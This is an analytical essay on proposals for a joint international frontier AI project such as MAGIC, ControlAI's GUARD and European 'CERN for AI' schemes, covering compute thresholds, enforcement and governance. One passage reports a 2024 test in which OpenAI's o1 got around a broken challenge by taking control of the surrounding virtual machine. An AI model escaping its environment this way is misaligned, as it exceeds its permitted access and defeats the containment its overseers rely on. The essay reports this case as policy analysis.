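# Proposals for a single joint frontier AI project, and how they fit with attacks on Big Tech

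## What a joint frontier AI project is, and the apparent contradiction

A joint frontier AI project is an organisation that several states would own or govern together and that would develop the most capable AI systems on their behalf. In some proposals it works alongside private developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In others it is exclusive, meaning that no company or government outside it may lawfully build AI above a set limit. No exclusive project exists. Most people who want one believe that sufficiently advanced AI could escape human control and cause human extinction, and that competing firms will not take enough care to prevent this.

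Many of them also object that a handful of companies already has too much power over AI, and the two positions look hard to combine. The investor Ian Hogarth took both in an April 2023 essay in the Financial Times. He was angry that a few private firms could make choices affecting everyone alive with no democratic check on them. He then proposed confining work on what he called "God-like AI" to one secure facility and outlawing it everywhere else. Six months later, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) called for a single developer: "MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI". Miotti also complained about companies that month. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) contrasted MAGIC with "a race between corporations" and promised that it would bring "democratic oversight".

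Whether the contradiction is real depends on what the advocates think is wrong with the companies, and they do not always give the same answer. If the problem is that there are so few companies, then one developer is worse than five. If the problem is haste, the profit motive, or that nobody outside can overrule the owners, a single public body might solve it, but might also end up with the same problem.

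### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary widely. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train or run a model. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

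Proposals for an exclusive project usually set the legal limit in terms of compute, because large training runs need many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge how capable a model is. *We can prevent AI disaster*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a summary of MAGIC that compares such a limit with the controls states already place on uranium. The comparison is imperfect because better training methods get more capability out of the same amount of compute, so a fixed limit allows stronger models over time.

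Four historical bodies come up again and again as models:

- CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states established in 1954 to do together what none of them could do alone.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites, and it develops no weapons or reactors of its own.
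- The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs.
- Intelsat was a consortium of states, founded in 1964, that owned and ran a shared network of communications satellites and weighted its members' votes by investment.

### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

Of the four names, CERN's has been used the most and the least consistently. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy traces the phrase "CERN for AI" to a talk by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus at a Geneva summit in 2017. CLAIRE, a European network of AI researchers, was using it by 2018 to call for publicly owned computing infrastructure and research, as its *CERN for AI* shows. In a 2023 student project for an AI governance course, Wright complained that some of the proposals were vague and that it was unclear whether they aimed at safer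 or more capable AI.

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank, has since catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that carry the label. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the LessWrong forum by one of the drafters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, summarises the result in a reply that its author wrote with help from Claude, an AI model. According to this second-hand summary, the institute found the label used for four quite different things: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to keep Europe competitive in compute, and a joint project to build frontier models. The proposals fall into three groups according to how they treat the existing companies, which is what matters for the question of power.

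Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* for merging frontier efforts into one secure, safe and transparent project. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a similar plan. Its "CERN" would "centralise frontier model training runs in one facility" and share out the resulting models, while a separate inspectorate would monitor how countries used their compute. Only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import chips in quantity. This restriction matters because someone could start a rival project after the merger. Keeping a single project requires some power to stop newcomers, whether through a chip embargo or an outright ban.

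One version of the joint project is a public laboratory that competes with the companies. Its main advocate in Brussels is a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations (formerly the International Center for Future Generations). The think tank's report *CERN for AI* calls for €30–35 billion over three years to give a European institute competitive compute, and would make trustworthy AI the institute's core scientific mission. Its *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* suggests the EU could gain a "multi-trillion euro market share". The plan would not require any laboratory in California to close.

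A **safety research centre** would study risks, test other people's systems and share results, but build no frontier models. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) consider an "AI Safety Project" of this kind in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes a similar, CERN-like body with its own data centres and wider international collaboration on AI risks. It would be open to researchers from countries that lack computing resources. It would also need to manage relations with the commercial laboratories, which would presumably go on building the models.

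According to the LessWrong post, versions of the proposal come up regularly, but almost nobody argues explicitly for a pause combined with a merger of all the companies. This is one person's impression, formed among people who prefer an inspectorate, but it fits the rest of the record. The exclusive project is a minority position even under its most popular name, "CERN for AI", because most people who use that name want an additional laboratory or research centre.

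### What the European Commission has backed

The Commission has committed money to European competitors of the American and Chinese companies. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe. Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development* (2025) reports that the plan included a €20 billion fund for four "AI gigafactories" (data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each) and that von der Leyen called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI".

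The number of planned gigafactories has grown, and their schedule has slipped. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven, with up to €10 billion of public money. According to WPXI's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, an Associated Press report, the Commission hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* gives a timetable of bids by 12 November 2026, decisions by early 2027, and construction later that year. In Brussels in late November, von der Leyen said the gigafactories must not be delayed further.

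Her reasons, as TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor* reports them, were about dependence on other countries and had little to do with extinction. The United States had restricted foreign access to its most advanced models in June, and in October China had proposed export controls on model parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. If Europe relied on foreign AI, others could therefore hold back its progress. The report she was there to receive counted 59 notable AI models from the United States in the previous year, 35 from China and two from Europe, including Britain.

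A data centre that rents out chips is very different from a laboratory with a common research programme, as critics have pointed out. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* notes that CERN rests on a binding treaty between governments, which gave it the stability to grow from a modest facility into the world's leading laboratory in its field. Some European AI scientists reject the comparison with CERN for a different reason. science-diplomacy.eu's *How to lobby for large international science projects* reports that they think the label is misleading and that AI research, unlike particle physics with its accelerator, does not need its computing power in one place.

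Two later schemes come closer to building models. In June 2026 the Commission chose the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, to develop an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. The competition had asked for more than 400 billion parameters, a scale that *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026) associates with the most advanced systems. Size alone does not put a model at the frontier, and it is not yet known whether this one will get there.

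The other scheme is the closest thing Europe has so far to a joint project. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, describes it as a pooling of public computing capacity and private investment. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, a consortium of states will hold the public compute and own the shares in a non-profit laboratory, which will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the compute among them. The laboratory plans to study models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science, and to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

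EFAI is small for its ambitions. Its first phase is to raise just over €1 billion, about a thirtieth of what the Centre for Future Generations thought necessary. Private partners have promised €800 million of this over five years, partly in computing time and engineering support. The seven states are considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously, or roughly a ninth of the processors planned for one gigafactory. Although the project aims for independence, it relies partly on a foreign supplier, the American chip maker AMD, which is one of its founding partners.

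EFAI also leaves every other developer free to continue its work. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes its purpose as reducing reliance on US and Chinese providers. Someone who thinks a few American companies have too much power over AI can consistently support it, since another laboratory, answerable to seven governments, would spread that power a little more widely. They can also consistently support a safety centre, since it would have no frontier models to control.

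The LessWrong post makes the usual safety objection to a public competitor. It argues that, without a pause, a new European laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the leaders and do little to reduce the danger. If it did catch up, the race would have one more competitor. The contradiction with attacks on Big Tech arises only when the joint project replaces all other developers.

### From Hogarth's island to MAGIC

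Hogarth called his proposed facility "the Island". Researchers would work there under the strongest security available, and a system could leave for commercial use only after they had shown it to be safe. MAGIC later adopted much of this plan: the closed site, the ban on anyone else doing the same work, and the release of results only once they are safe.

A month after Hogarth's essay, OpenAI, one of the companies he was worried about, published a post titled "Governance of superintelligence". In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that leading governments might set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. They also wanted an international authority like the IAEA to inspect any effort above some threshold of capability or compute. The post treated the merged project as only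 one option and did not ask for a world monopoly, but it shows that company leaders, as well as the companies' enemies, have raised the idea of a single project. Company leaders now mostly favour an inspection authority. According to the LessWrong post, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both called for an equivalent of the IAEA around the India AI Impact Summit.

MAGIC followed in October 2023. Miotti co-wrote it while working at Conjecture, a London company that researches how to keep AI systems under human control. He went on to lead ControlAI, a campaign group that presses governments to prohibit superintelligence and that published the plan *A Narrow Path* in 2024.

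Two older American non-profits belong to the same debate. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies and is best known for its March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month halt to the training of systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, has worked on the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s and now argues that states should stop its development by treaty. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists the drawbacks of this approach, including that it "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", although MIRI judges that risk smaller than the one the world already faces.

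## MAGIC: one lawful developer of advanced AI

The MAGIC paper came out in October 2023, a few weeks before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. Hausenloy and colleagues present their proposed single laboratory as one possible future and do not claim it is the only answer.

### Why the authors want a single site

Some proposals for governing AI rely on auditors who examine a system after its developer has built it. The MAGIC paper argues that this is too late, because a system can gain abilities quickly during training, and a dangerous one might exist before anyone had examined it. Governments control biological weapons without waiting for someone to engineer one. The paper argues that someone must likewise monitor AI development continuously and be able to abort training at signs of danger. It concludes that this requires one centralised facility and a ban on advanced AI development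 elsewhere.

The case for watching development is good. Conjecture's *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023), a set of recommendations from Miotti's employer at the time, explains what is wrong with testing a model only at the end. Testers mostly try many different prompts, so they find only the abilities that those prompts happen to bring out. And if a regulator can forbid a model's release but not its training, the developer still ends up with a finished model, which someone can steal, leak, use inside the company or deploy in another country.

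The argument from there to a single facility is much weaker. The MAGIC paper cites *Model evaluation for extreme risks* by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) as its example of testing after the fact, but that paper proposes tests throughout development. Developers would study weaker models before a large run to forecast what it might produce, test the new model at regular intervals during training, and pause if the results were worrying. Eventually they might need permission from an outside auditor or regulator to start a risky run. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which the MAGIC paper also cites, asks for tests of dangerous capabilities during training as well. Conjecture itself wanted the British government to have the power to halt companies' training runs. These measures would all supervise development closely without requiring a monopoly.

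A defender of MAGIC could fill the gap with other premises. A company that pauses may lose ground to its rivals, so it has a reason to resist its inspectors, and its government may have a reason to let it do so. Each additional site is another place a model can leak from. And as Miotti and Wasil point out in *Taking control*, no developer has a method that provably removes a dangerous ability if a test finds one. These are good reasons to have few developers and to slow them down, but they do not establish that there should be only one. MAGIC's staff would also have to decide when to abort a run using the same imperfect tests as everyone else.

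*We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, Miotti's essay for TIME magazine, presents the argument to the public and has the same gap. It compares the ban with the rules on engineering lethal pathogens, which states either outlaw or allow only in laboratories with very strict containment. But dozens of such laboratories exist, so the comparison supports licensing a number of well-guarded sites rather than only one. CERN, the essay's other example, has no legal monopoly. Any country may build its own particle collider, though the price stops most of them.

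### Four features and their drawbacks

MAGIC would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. Exclusive means that only MAGIC could train a model with more than a set amount of compute. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to attract the best researchers, since nobody else could offer them the work. They admit that better algorithms would erode a fixed limit, so they propose lowering it over time, which would gradually extend the ban to smaller developers.

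The safety mandate comes with a procedure for deciding when to build a stronger model. MAGIC's researchers would start at the level of the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and rework the design until people could follow how a model reaches its answers and could set firm bounds on what it does. Their first goal would be a model no more capable than existing ones but provably safe. They would then expand capabilities slowly, and whenever they could not prove a model safe, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. The proposal does not specify who would judge the proof, though it allows that an outside auditor could complement MAGIC. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil leave the decision to world leaders together with MAGIC's researchers, who would therefore help decide whether they may build the next model they want to build.

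Nobody knows whether provably safe models of this kind are possible. The MAGIC paper concedes that it lacks substantial empirical evidence for safer designs, and it mentions two candidates. One is "cognitive emulation", Conjecture's own research programme, which would make a system predictable by having it imitate human reasoning. The other is the "open agency" model, which separates a system's picture of the world from its planning and acting. The paper says that an ordinary "black box" model (one whose inner workings nobody understands) with more compute would probably outperform any such design.

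This is perhaps their best argument for a ban. If making AI safer reduces its performance, safe designs will not survive in an open market unless someone keeps the faster ones out. But strict rules that bound every developer equally might do that too, so the argument does not show that a monopoly is needed. MAGIC would also have to vet its safety research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. A technique for getting the same ability out of a smaller black box could make AI safer, but anyone who applied it to the largest models could make them much stronger.

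Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. The most sensitive computers would have no connection to the internet. Scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison if they disclosed secrets. Non-compete clauses would keep them from similar projects after they left. The proposal suggests a neutral location such as Singapore. It cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can be kept secret. The project is a poor example, because Klaus Fuchs, one of its physicists, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

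The MAGIC paper admits that secrecy and centralisation could slow research down, and that several groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. It therefore allows for a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, with somewhat weaker security and control. This concession changes the proposal more than the paper acknowledges. If nine laboratories can work safely under common rules, the essential feature is who owns and governs them, and a single site is only a convenience. MAGIC would then differ from a handful of closely inspected companies mainly in its public ownership and lack of competition.

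The fourth feature is collective membership. The United States and China might sponsor the treaty with a first group of countries, but the founders would have to promise early on that every other country could join. The authors rightly note that poorer countries can hardly restrain large technology companies on their own, although they are likely to suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI. MAGIC would give these countries some influence, but it is unclear how much. The authors admit that openness conflicts with security, and they propose broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research. Most members would give up the right to build advanced AI in return for greater safety and a share in the products of a laboratory that few of their citizens could enter.

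The first of those products would be scientific results from narrow systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. MAGIC would check that a result was safe and then give it to every member, which is easy because copying information costs almost nothing. General-purpose systems would come later. The paper predicts that these will automate a large fraction of paid work, and it calls for an equitable distribution of the profits without giving a formula. Rival states would find it much harder to negotiate the division of this income than to share a protein structure, which every country can have at once.

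### How states would enforce the ban

The enforcement plan has several layers:

1. States set two limits on the size of a training run. Nothing changes for runs below the lower one, the Frontier Threshold. Above it, a developer must report to its national regulator and submit to closer monitoring and regular audits. Runs that reach the higher limit, the Horizon Threshold, are illegal by default outside MAGIC.
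2. Each member orders the cloud-computing companies on its territory, which rent chips to most AI developers, to block any run above a fixed size. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP.
3. Members check that the others are enforcing the ban, possibly through inspectors with physical access to data centres.
4. Members keep a directory of advanced chips. In 2023 most commercial buyers could purchase Nvidia's H100, a leading chip for training large models, and nobody tracked where the chips went.
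5. Members refuse to export the chips, their designs and the equipment that makes them to countries that stay outside the treaty or break its rules.

The MAGIC paper says the second step needs no new monitoring at home, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs for business reasons. This looks optimistic. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, but it may not know whether the customer is training one large model, training several small ones or running a finished one. Some developers, such as Elon Musk's company xAI, also own data centres, where no cloud company could refuse them service. The paper suggests that data centres might have to disclose large runs, which would cover these cases but would be a new duty.

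The MAGIC paper sets aside political feasibility and the legislation that a ban would need. In its scenario, the United States and a few other countries with oversight of most advanced development each impose a national moratorium, and a treaty grows out of these. Its main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The makers of those chemicals had a substitute to sell, but MAGIC's substitute, a provably safe AI, does not exist yet, so companies and states would have to give up far more.

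### What a limit of 10^24 FLOP would catch

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is low. By a rough calculation, a thousand H100s would reach it in about 29 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. If each chip achieves 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, a thousand of them perform 4 × 10^17 a second and reach the limit in 2.5 million seconds.

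Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates how much compute went into well-known models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists OpenAI's GPT-4 as the first to pass 10^25 FLOP, and the institute's estimate for it is about 2 × 10^25. For Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, Epoch AI gives about 5 × 10^26, which made it the largest training run then known. At the same assumed speed:

| Training run | FLOP | Multiple of the limit | On 1,000 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
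|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC's suggested limit | 10^24 | 1 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 | 20 | 19 months | 6 days |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 500 | 40 years | 5 months |

The assumed speed is about right and perhaps a little low. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which at this speed comes to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also estimates the cost at $490 million, or about $2 per H100-hour. At that price, a run at the limit, which takes roughly 700,000 H100-hours, would cost about $1.4 million.

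That low price would make the ban harder to enforce. Hausenloy and colleagues quote an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. Inspectors could monitor 30 organisations, but the proposed ban starts far below the state of the art, and thousands of companies, universities and rich individuals can afford $1.4 million. The number of actors to monitor would grow if MAGIC lowered the limit as algorithms improved.

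The limit was also below the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, seven months before the paper. A ban at 10^24 would have prevented companies from training another GPT-4, as well as anything larger. The gap is much wider now. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a factor of 500 represents nearly four years of growth. It has counted more than 30 models at GPT-4's scale and, by extrapolating the trend, projected around 30 above 10^26 by the start of 2027.

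The MAGIC paper is less clear about models that companies have already released. It proposes a ban on training runs, which would leave existing models on sale and forbid only their successors. It does not settle how to count a run that starts from an existing model. If only the new training counts, a company could keep improving GPT-4 in steps of less than 10^24 FLOP each. If the original training counts too, even a small adjustment to GPT-4 would be illegal.

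A more basic objection is that compute should not decide what is legal. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute limits to identify models that need a closer look, and using tests and risk assessments to help decide which safeguards each model needs. The Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by leading AI companies, takes the same view. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that a compute limit can miss small models with harmful abilities and catch large ones that are benign. The companies have an obvious interest in avoiding a hard ceiling, but their point is still valid. An advocate of MAGIC would reply that this approach goes back to relying on tests that nobody can yet trust.

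For now, a limit on compute would still stop companies from building models on the scale of GPT-5. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which seems to support the critics. But that comparison covers only the final training run. GPT-5 probably needed more compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI's experiments are included, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to return to larger runs.

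### Who proves what, and who can switch it off

*Taking control*, which Miotti and Wasil wrote for the British summit, first criticizes the voluntary promises of AI companies. Anthropic had just published a "responsible scaling policy", promising to test its models for dangerous abilities and to strengthen its safeguards as those abilities grew. Miotti and Wasil object that such policies treat a model as safe until a test shows otherwise. The company also decides how much risk is acceptable and may abandon the policy if it thinks a competitor is behaving dangerously.

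They would reverse the burden of proof. Their plan has two limits like those in the MAGIC paper, under different names. Above the "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, only MAGIC may build models. Between that and a lower "danger threshold", a company may build a model if it convinces a regulator that the risk of extinction is acceptably low. It might have to show, for example, that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that breaking the model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. The plan draws on nuclear safety, where American regulators set a numerical limit on the extra cancer risk for people who live near a reactor.

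The comparison is hard to apply because engineers can estimate how often a reactor's parts will fail, but nobody can do the same for an AI system's behaviour. Miotti and Wasil acknowledge that experts do not know how to provide the evidence the proposal requires. If regulators applied the rule strictly, they would in effect ban the regulated middle tier too, until someone found a way to provide that evidence.

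They also want a "kill switch" consisting of a monitoring system to detect danger, an alarm to alert officials, and the means to halt a training run or cut off access to a released model. Governments would test it in regular drills. In one suggested drill, officials would pretend that users had found a way to carry out dangerous cyberattacks with ChatGPT, then work with OpenAI to take the service down for a few minutes. This is one of their more practical ideas, and a government could adopt it without creating MAGIC.

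In the full plan, though, MAGIC itself would maintain the switch, set both thresholds, and certify the national regulators who supervise companies. It would also remain the only organisation allowed to build above the upper limit. This would make it both regulator and developer, a double role the IAEA does not have. Someone who objects to AI companies making their own rules and judging their own safety has reason to be uneasy about MAGIC, which would do both and also set the rules for everyone else.

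Miotti and Wasil cite one poll in which 82 per cent of Americans did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and another in which 78 per cent of British respondents supported a "global watchdog" for powerful systems. Neither figure measures support for a monopoly, and a watchdog sounds more like a body that inspects AI developers than one that builds AI.

Under the proposed timetable, the United States or Britain would impose a national cap at once, a second summit would consider a treaty after six months, and most of the major AI powers would sign within a year. Members would pressure the rest with sanctions and by withholding chips. None of the major powers signed such a treaty.

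### The draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) put the ban into legal language in November 2023. The draft sets the moratorium threshold at 10^24 FLOP and the danger threshold at 10^21, and member states would review both at yearly conferences in Geneva. The danger threshold is very strict. At the speed assumed above, a single H100 reaches it in 29 days. According to Epoch AI, two of DeepMind's Go-playing programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, passed 10^23 in 2017, a hundred times the danger threshold. Developers of similar programs would have to show that they were following safeguards such as risk assessments or outside audits, which is hard to reconcile with the promise in *Taking control* that the vast majority of AI work could continue unimpeded.

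The draft also covers models that have already been released. States would have to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of any system above the moratorium threshold, for civilian or military purposes. Companies would have to withdraw and delete GPT-4 and everything larger. If a developer had published such a model's parameters for anyone to download, every private copy would become illegal, and no government could be sure of finding them all.

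The draft treaty's definition of a FLOP would undo much of this. Miotti defines it as a 32-bit operation, meaning one on numbers that take up 32 binary digits, but developers do most of their training with 16-bit or smaller numbers because it is faster. Read literally, the treaty would not count most of the operations in a modern training run. An agreed conversion rate between the formats would solve the problem, but the draft doesn't include one.

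The draft does not give any laboratory the exclusive right that the MAGIC paper calls for. Members would promise only to negotiate in good faith over an international agency that would enforce the treaty, adjust the thresholds and study how to control powerful systems. The text does not exempt this agency from the ban, and some opponents of superintelligence would reject such an exemption. The agency could lift the moratorium threshold once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. Since the threshold applies to everyone, lifting it might also allow companies to resume developing advanced AI. A separate clause prohibits AGI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they use, and the draft does not specify whether that prohibition would end at the same time.

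The treaty's enforcement provisions are weak for such a broad ban. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate access for independent inspectors later. They would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each have a veto. The treaty would come into force after only two ratifications, so it could begin without the United States or China. Any member could leave on six months' notice by citing a threat to its supreme interests. This clause closely follows the wording of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from which North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A country that left would keep its chips, and with 100,000 of them it could exceed the old limit within a day.

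Miotti has since emphasized the ban more than the laboratory. In ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, the joint laboratory, now called GUARD, comes only after a ban.

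## A Narrow Path: a ban first, then a joint laboratory

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. Miotti wrote it with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, and explained it soon afterwards on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in the episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He expected superintelligence within three to fifteen years and doubted that the companies building it had a plan to control it. He pointed out that even if one of them found a method, its rivals and foreign governments might not use it.

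ControlAI's plan has three phases. In Phase 0 (Safety), countries pass laws to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1 (Stability), they set up international institutions, including the joint laboratory GUARD, so that rivalry between states doesn't undo those laws. In Phase 2 (Flourishing), scientists learn to build "transformative AI", which could automate much of the economy but would remain a tool under human control.

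The ban has to hold for 20 years. Miotti calls this number a "forcing function" because it makes the authors check whether their measures together would last that long. He thinks states could finish the institutions and the science sooner if they hurried, so GUARD would not have to wait until the 2040s.

### What Phase 0 prohibits

Besides superintelligence itself, Phase 0 prohibits three kinds of AI that could lead to it or get around other safeguards.

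A Narrow Path would ban AIs from improving other AIs. To spare ordinary software, ControlAI applies this rule only to "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing the code themselves. Miotti's example of a violation was GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. Developers could still use AI to transcribe their meetings, and Nvidia could use it to design chips. Miotti acknowledged that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their companies' models to work faster, and he left borderline cases to the courts. When ControlAI announced the plan online, one reader objected that nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, consists of found systems. Another thought the rule would be too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter.

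A Narrow Path would ban any AI that can break out of the environment its developer has put it in. Miotti cited a test of OpenAI's o1 model in September 2024. The testers had given o1 a hacking challenge that was broken by mistake. It got past one barrier by gaining control of the surrounding virtual machine, and started a new copy of the challenge that it could solve, but it never left the server.

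Finally, no AI may be "unbounded", which means a developer must be able to show in advance what a system cannot do. This is fairly easy for a program that only looks for cancer in scans. Miotti believes it is possible for general systems too, for example by proving that a model learned no chemistry, but he concedes that nobody has done it.

Developers would also need licences for large models, and states would cap the total computing power in each data centre. The cap lets inspectors calculate how long a developer breaking the rules would need to train an illegal model, much as nuclear inspectors estimate how quickly a country could build a bomb. Figures from ControlAI's later brief for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, illustrate the calculation. The brief proposes licences for data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second and for training runs above 10^25 FLOP. A data centre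 with 10^17 FLOP per second, or about a hundred H100s, would need 100 million seconds at full speed to perform 10^25 FLOP, which is a little over three years. If its chips spent 60 per cent of the time waiting for data, it would need about eight years.

### The institutions of Phase 1

National laws would not be enough, because a country that obeyed them would be tempted to abandon them as others pulled ahead. ControlAI therefore proposes an International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the IAEA. It would track the world's stock of compute, check that each country had a licensing system, and verify that countries were enforcing the prohibitions. Countries would also monitor each other and impose sanctions on those that cheated.

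Inspectors could begin by visiting data centres, and might later rely on chips that check whether a training run has a valid licence. Gus Docker, who interviewed Miotti, asked what would happen if someone split a run between a hundred data centres to hide it. Miotti replied that this would be inefficient, because the chips in a large run must exchange data quickly and the internet is slow. He admitted that states would still need to look for such runs.

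Phase 1 also includes non-proliferation, which means limiting the most dangerous systems to a few holders. This would rule out publishing the parameters of sufficiently powerful models for anyone to download. Some people fear that such controls would require mass surveillance. Miotti replies that governments would need to watch only the few sites that hold dangerous AI, whereas they may have to watch every household if every household has it. This is a good reply, but it assumes that dangerous AI will continue to need large sites.

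The joint laboratory would be called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). Miotti described it as a "CERN for AI" with security like that of a national defence programme, where scientists could do more advanced research than the law allowed in private companies. It would give countries a reason to join the treaty and an alternative to racing each other. Once GUARD had proved a result safe, it would share that result with the treaty's signatories.

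Docker asked whether a country like Nigeria could count on receiving these benefits, since a discovery that helps people often helps weapon makers too. Miotti agreed that this problem would remain even if scientists learned to control AI. A stronger successor to AlphaFold, for instance, might help someone design a new pathogen. GUARD might therefore give some results only to member governments. Nigeria's government would receive something, but its companies and universities might not.

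Miotti's account of GUARD leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge its power. He did not explain who would own it or how its members would vote. He also did not give a numerical limit on the models it could train or say who could raise such a limit. He ruled out superintelligence as a goal, and that prohibition presumably applies to GUARD too. It is unclear whether GUARD's researchers could use one AI to improve another, which companies would not be allowed to do.

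He also did not explain who would decide that a result was "proven safe". As with MAGIC, no such proof is available yet. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, quotes Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. GUARD might have little to share for many years if it applied a strict standard, and it would be taking the same risk as the companies if it applied a lenient one.

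Bilge, one of Miotti's co-authors, had earlier made a more specific proposal. Scholefield and colleagues report that he wanted a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to build all models above 10^23 FLOP, with an absolute ceiling of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That ceiling is slightly above Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and a twentieth of its estimate for Grok 4. It would also bind the public laboratory, so governments could not use their monopoly to build whatever they liked. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed a more flexible version, in which a joint laboratory handles "tolerable" risks and nobody may take "unacceptable" ones until adequate controls exist. This would give a lot of power to whoever decided that the controls were adequate.

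### How GUARD differs from MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues called for an immediate restriction on advanced development outside MAGIC, and *Taking control* lists founding MAGIC among the steps governments should take at once. *A Narrow Path* puts national bans first. This lets governments start restricting AI before they agree on where to put a laboratory, who should run it and how to divide its products. The bans would still be worth having if the talks about GUARD failed.

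GUARD is also exclusive, since it could do research forbidden to companies, but it would probably leave companies more of the field than MAGIC would have. MAGIC would have been the only lawful developer above 10^24 FLOP. In its later brief, ControlAI sets the threshold for a training licence at 10^25 FLOP, and licensed companies could exceed it. Companies could therefore train models with amounts of compute that the earlier plan reserved for MAGIC.

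MAGIC's main task was research on controlling powerful AI, while GUARD is meant to make the treaty attractive and spread its benefits. MAGIC would also have handled emergency shutdowns and supervised national regulators while building AI itself. Those two jobs no longer clearly belong to the laboratory. In Phase 1, the Commission supervises countries and GUARD does research. This separation removes a serious conflict of interest, but only if the Commission can inspect GUARD and stop its work. Miotti wanted strong monitoring inside MAGIC but did not say who would do it.

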